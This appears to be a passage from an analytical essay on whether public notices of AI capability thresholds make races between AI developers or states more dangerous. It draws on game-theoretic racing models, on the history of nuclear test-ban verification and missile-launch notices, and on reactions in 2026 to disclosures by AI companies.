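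Suppose there are two teams, the enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A team with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own capability will choose a safety level of 0.75, so if it wins there is a 25% chance of disaster. If both teams publish their capabilities and the rival's is 1.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, the size of its lead, because otherwise the rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the rival's capability is 0.5 or less, the leader can choose complete safety without being overtaken, and the chance falls to zero.

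Publication therefore makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. The paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
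| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A public notice moves teams from knowing only their own capability to knowing every team's. With two bitter rivals and a μ of 2 or more, this raises the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and the losing team must then be weak too. When teams know every capability, the winner can be reckless if the two are merely close in capability, which happens more often. But at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, publication makes the race safer, and with five hostile teams it makes almost no difference.

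Teams are safest when they don't even know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that tests its models every few months knows more about its own capability than those researchers did.

### Adding luck to the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, make winning partly a matter of luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, then

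chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 points gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20.

In the main example, with high enmity, disclosure lowers the risk when m is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher. When m is low, the race depends largely on luck, so cutting corners gains a state little and even close rivals stay fairly careful. Disclosure also shows weak states that they are far behind, so they stop taking risks to compete. At high m, a small lead almost guarantees victory, and the danger of close rivals cutting corners outweighs this benefit.

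Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the US government could forecast how long the work would take and was spending heavily to finish sooner. If AI follows this pattern, notices will be safer early in an AGI project than in its last few months. A notice that makes further progress sound quick and certain could also do harm by leading rivals to overestimate how decisive the race is.

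Secrecy can also cause a race, as a historical example from Emery-Xu and colleagues shows. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States quickly built its own in response. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credibly sharing the true figures might have prevented the build-up.

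Sputnik, the first satellite, had the opposite effect. The Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its lead by launching it in October 1957, when the United States was close behind. The Americans then gave priority to their own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to build their own. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because each outcome had many other causes and the researchers chose the cases to fit. They suggest that an unverifiable boast is worse than silence or a notice that others can check.

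In another version of the model, the loser's work can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own care. This version fits AI companies better, since several already use powerful models internally and an accident at any one could harm everyone.

### Regulators, agreements and public pressure

In either model, a team can respond to a notice only by changing its level of safety. It can't raise more money, leave the race or propose a deal, and nobody outside the race can intervene. A regulator could change the result considerably. In the example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, suppose the law requires every team to keep its safety at 0.5 or above. The rival can no longer drop all its precautions, so the leader can raise its own level to 0.8 without falling behind. The chance of disaster falls from 70% to 20%, even though both teams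 know exactly how close the race is.

Agreements could also help. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing if both sides do better by keeping it. The lagging state has to believe that the leader is ahead, so some disclosure is probably necessary. Armstrong and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need.

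Public pressure can also come from inside the companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. A notice could give such a campaign evidence and a specific AI system to discuss. It could equally help a company's investors argue for more spending, and neither model shows which effect would be larger.

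### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Rivals can also disagree about whether anyone has crossed a threshold. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), an account by one of the negotiators, says the delegations left the number to their leaders. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100. The US side then raised the figure because the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these three limits. The highest was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons development.

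To estimate the size of a Soviet test, US officials measured P waves, the first seismic waves to reach distant stations, and used a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

They had fitted A and B to explosions in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of equal size. US scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, it gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

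In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction, but chose one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating the tests. If Kazakhstan had the same bias as the Alaskan site, a factor of 3.75, half the correction would leave the estimates too high by a factor of about 1.9 (√3.75, because the formula uses logarithms). A legal 150-kiloton test would then appear to be about 290 kilotons.

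From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact and as a reason to distrust the agreement. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for geology. Even with the best estimate of the correction for geology, a few Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit, but van der Vink and Paine found that all were within the scatter expected from legal tests.

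Some of that scatter is unavoidable. Even with a perfect correction, a test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would measure above it about half the time. A country that ran five such tests would have a 97% chance of at least one apparent violation (1 − 0.5^5). The treaty partly allowed for mistakes with what became known as the "whoops" clause, which excused one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

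To correct the bias, the treaty also required each side to give the other the true yields of two tests at each geologically distinct site, but only after ratification. Some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately, but the data that would have improved the measurements was due only after ratification. The two countries exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

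That year they also carried out joint experiments. Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure the yield of an American test by the method the US government preferred. A cable is buried about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes and shortens it indicates the yield. The cable measurement was reportedly 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. US officials said the true yield was below the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons. Neither government treated the result as cheating. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with leading to ratification in December 1990.

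### Measurement error between AI rivals

A shared threshold for pretraining loss could easily repeat the Nevada mistake because companies use different tokenizers, as Davidmanheim warned. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 720. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,200, their average losses per token are 0.72 and 0.60. With a threshold of 0.70, only the second company seems to have crossed it. A regulator that corrected for half the difference, by counting the second company's tokens as 1,100, would get 0.65 and still reach the wrong conclusion.

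The US panel called its small correction conservative, but it was conservative only from the American point of view. A cautious regulator might similarly prefer to overestimate an AI model's capabilities, which is reasonable for a confidential warning. But if the regulator publishes the estimate, rivals may believe the company is further ahead than it is and hurry to catch up. Companies also have commercial reasons to accuse one another of hiding that they have crossed a threshold, and they could do so honestly when a score is close to it.

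To calibrate the measurements before the rule takes effect, each company could run the same few open-weight models through its tests and give the results to an outside body. Comparing the results would show how much the companies' methods differ. The body should also publish its formula. The United States kept the values of A and B secret, so the Soviet government could not check the calculation behind the accusations. Combining independent measurements would also improve accuracy. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that three independent seismic methods, each accurate to within a factor of 2, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.5.

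### Notice of missile launches

A 1988 agreement avoided most of these measurement problems. On 31 May the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice had to give the planned date, launch area and impact area. This was meant to keep either side from mistaking a test for the start of an attack.

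The duty applied to every launch, however capable the missile, so a notice was not a sign of anything unusual. Nobody had to estimate a yield or decide whether an improvement was significant. The closest equivalent for AI would be a notice before every large training run or every new model's first internal use. That would be easy to check, but outsiders would learn little from it about what the model could do. The agreement's effect is also hard to measure, because a false alarm that it prevented would leave no trace.

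### Reactions in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining progress looked much faster in the months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the announcement can't have started the acceleration. Cotra and Denain date it to February, about two months before the announcement, and work on the models released then must have begun even earlier. With only 13 models in the data, a smaller change after April would be hard to detect.

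Government action is equally hard to attribute to the announcement. The executive order on voluntary vetting before release came in June, two months later, and concerns the kind of national security risk that Mythos Preview had made prominent. A connection is plausible, but many other things happened in those two months.

Records showing that rivals moved computing power to research, brought forward a training run or shortened their safety tests soon after an announcement would be evidence that it made them speed up. A rival's public statement that it now has to move faster is weaker evidence, because the company may have planned to speed up anyway and be using the announcement as an excuse.

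The reaction to OpenAI's loss figures in November is better documented. Pachocki judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh the help to competitors. Some outsiders used the figures to pressure OpenAI's rivals. According to Mowshowitz, Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and Cotra hoped other companies would do the same. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

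Anthropic published its own curve twelve days after OpenAI, and Kaplan described this as responding "in kind". 机器之心 noticed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was much more capable overall than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI's disclosure had thus led Anthropic to reveal a capability jump that no law required it to report.

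This one exchange is not enough to show that announcements usually make rivals more open. Anthropic's chief executive had already called for a coordinated slowdown in September, and any extra effort by competitors would take months to become visible. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman took staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, but stresses how hard it would be to get every developer to agree.

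Anthropic also committed to an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, and to a six-week delay to a pretraining run, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland's modelling suggests that the wait, if kept up, would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks, and that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei announced both commitments eight days after OpenAI published its figures, but the timing does not show that OpenAI's publication prompted them.

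### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China announced in September 2026 that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

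The US and Chinese announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident. An AI agent breaking into a foreign network would presumably count, but a large jump in a model's capabilities that harmed nobody probably would not, unless the governments agreed to include such jumps. Including them would be most useful when one government had already heard rumours of a secret project and was inclined to assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles.

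Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that it was serious about a deal. This would send a stronger signal than giving notice, but it is riskier because China might use the pause to catch up. Still, a notice combined with some restraint is harder to read as a threat than a notice alone.

### Making a notice less provocative

If every project reported on the first of each month, whether or not its models had improved, the timing of a report would no longer suggest that something important had happened that week. The public might have to wait up to a month for the news, though the regulator could already have a confidential report during that time. Quarterly dates would be too far apart once AI had sped up research.

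An outside body could also collect the reports in advance and publish them together. No company would then have to reveal its position first or be able to time its notice to overshadow a competitor's. The racing models are a reason for caution, since publishing all the scores at once might show that two hostile rivals were almost level. Joint publication is therefore safest when a regulator can already enforce minimum precautions.

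Reporting scores as ranges makes small differences less conspicuous. Suppose two companies score 158 and 155 on an index with an error of 3 points either way. Publishing the exact scores invites headlines about who is winning, while ranges of 155 to 161 and 152 to 158 correctly show that the order is uncertain. A deliberately vague range could backfire, however. If a company reported only a range of 150 to 170, a rival at 155 might plan as if the model had scored 170. The range should match the measurement error, and an outside evaluator should confirm it.

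Telling rivals privately first would give them time to ask questions before investors, politicians and journalists demanded a response. Between companies, this mostly gives competitors a head start. It makes more sense between governments, which could otherwise mistake a sudden announcement for a military threat. The notice could be 24 hours, as in the missile agreement. A government could use that time to ask through the incident channel what the model was for and who controlled it, and the public would find out only a day later.
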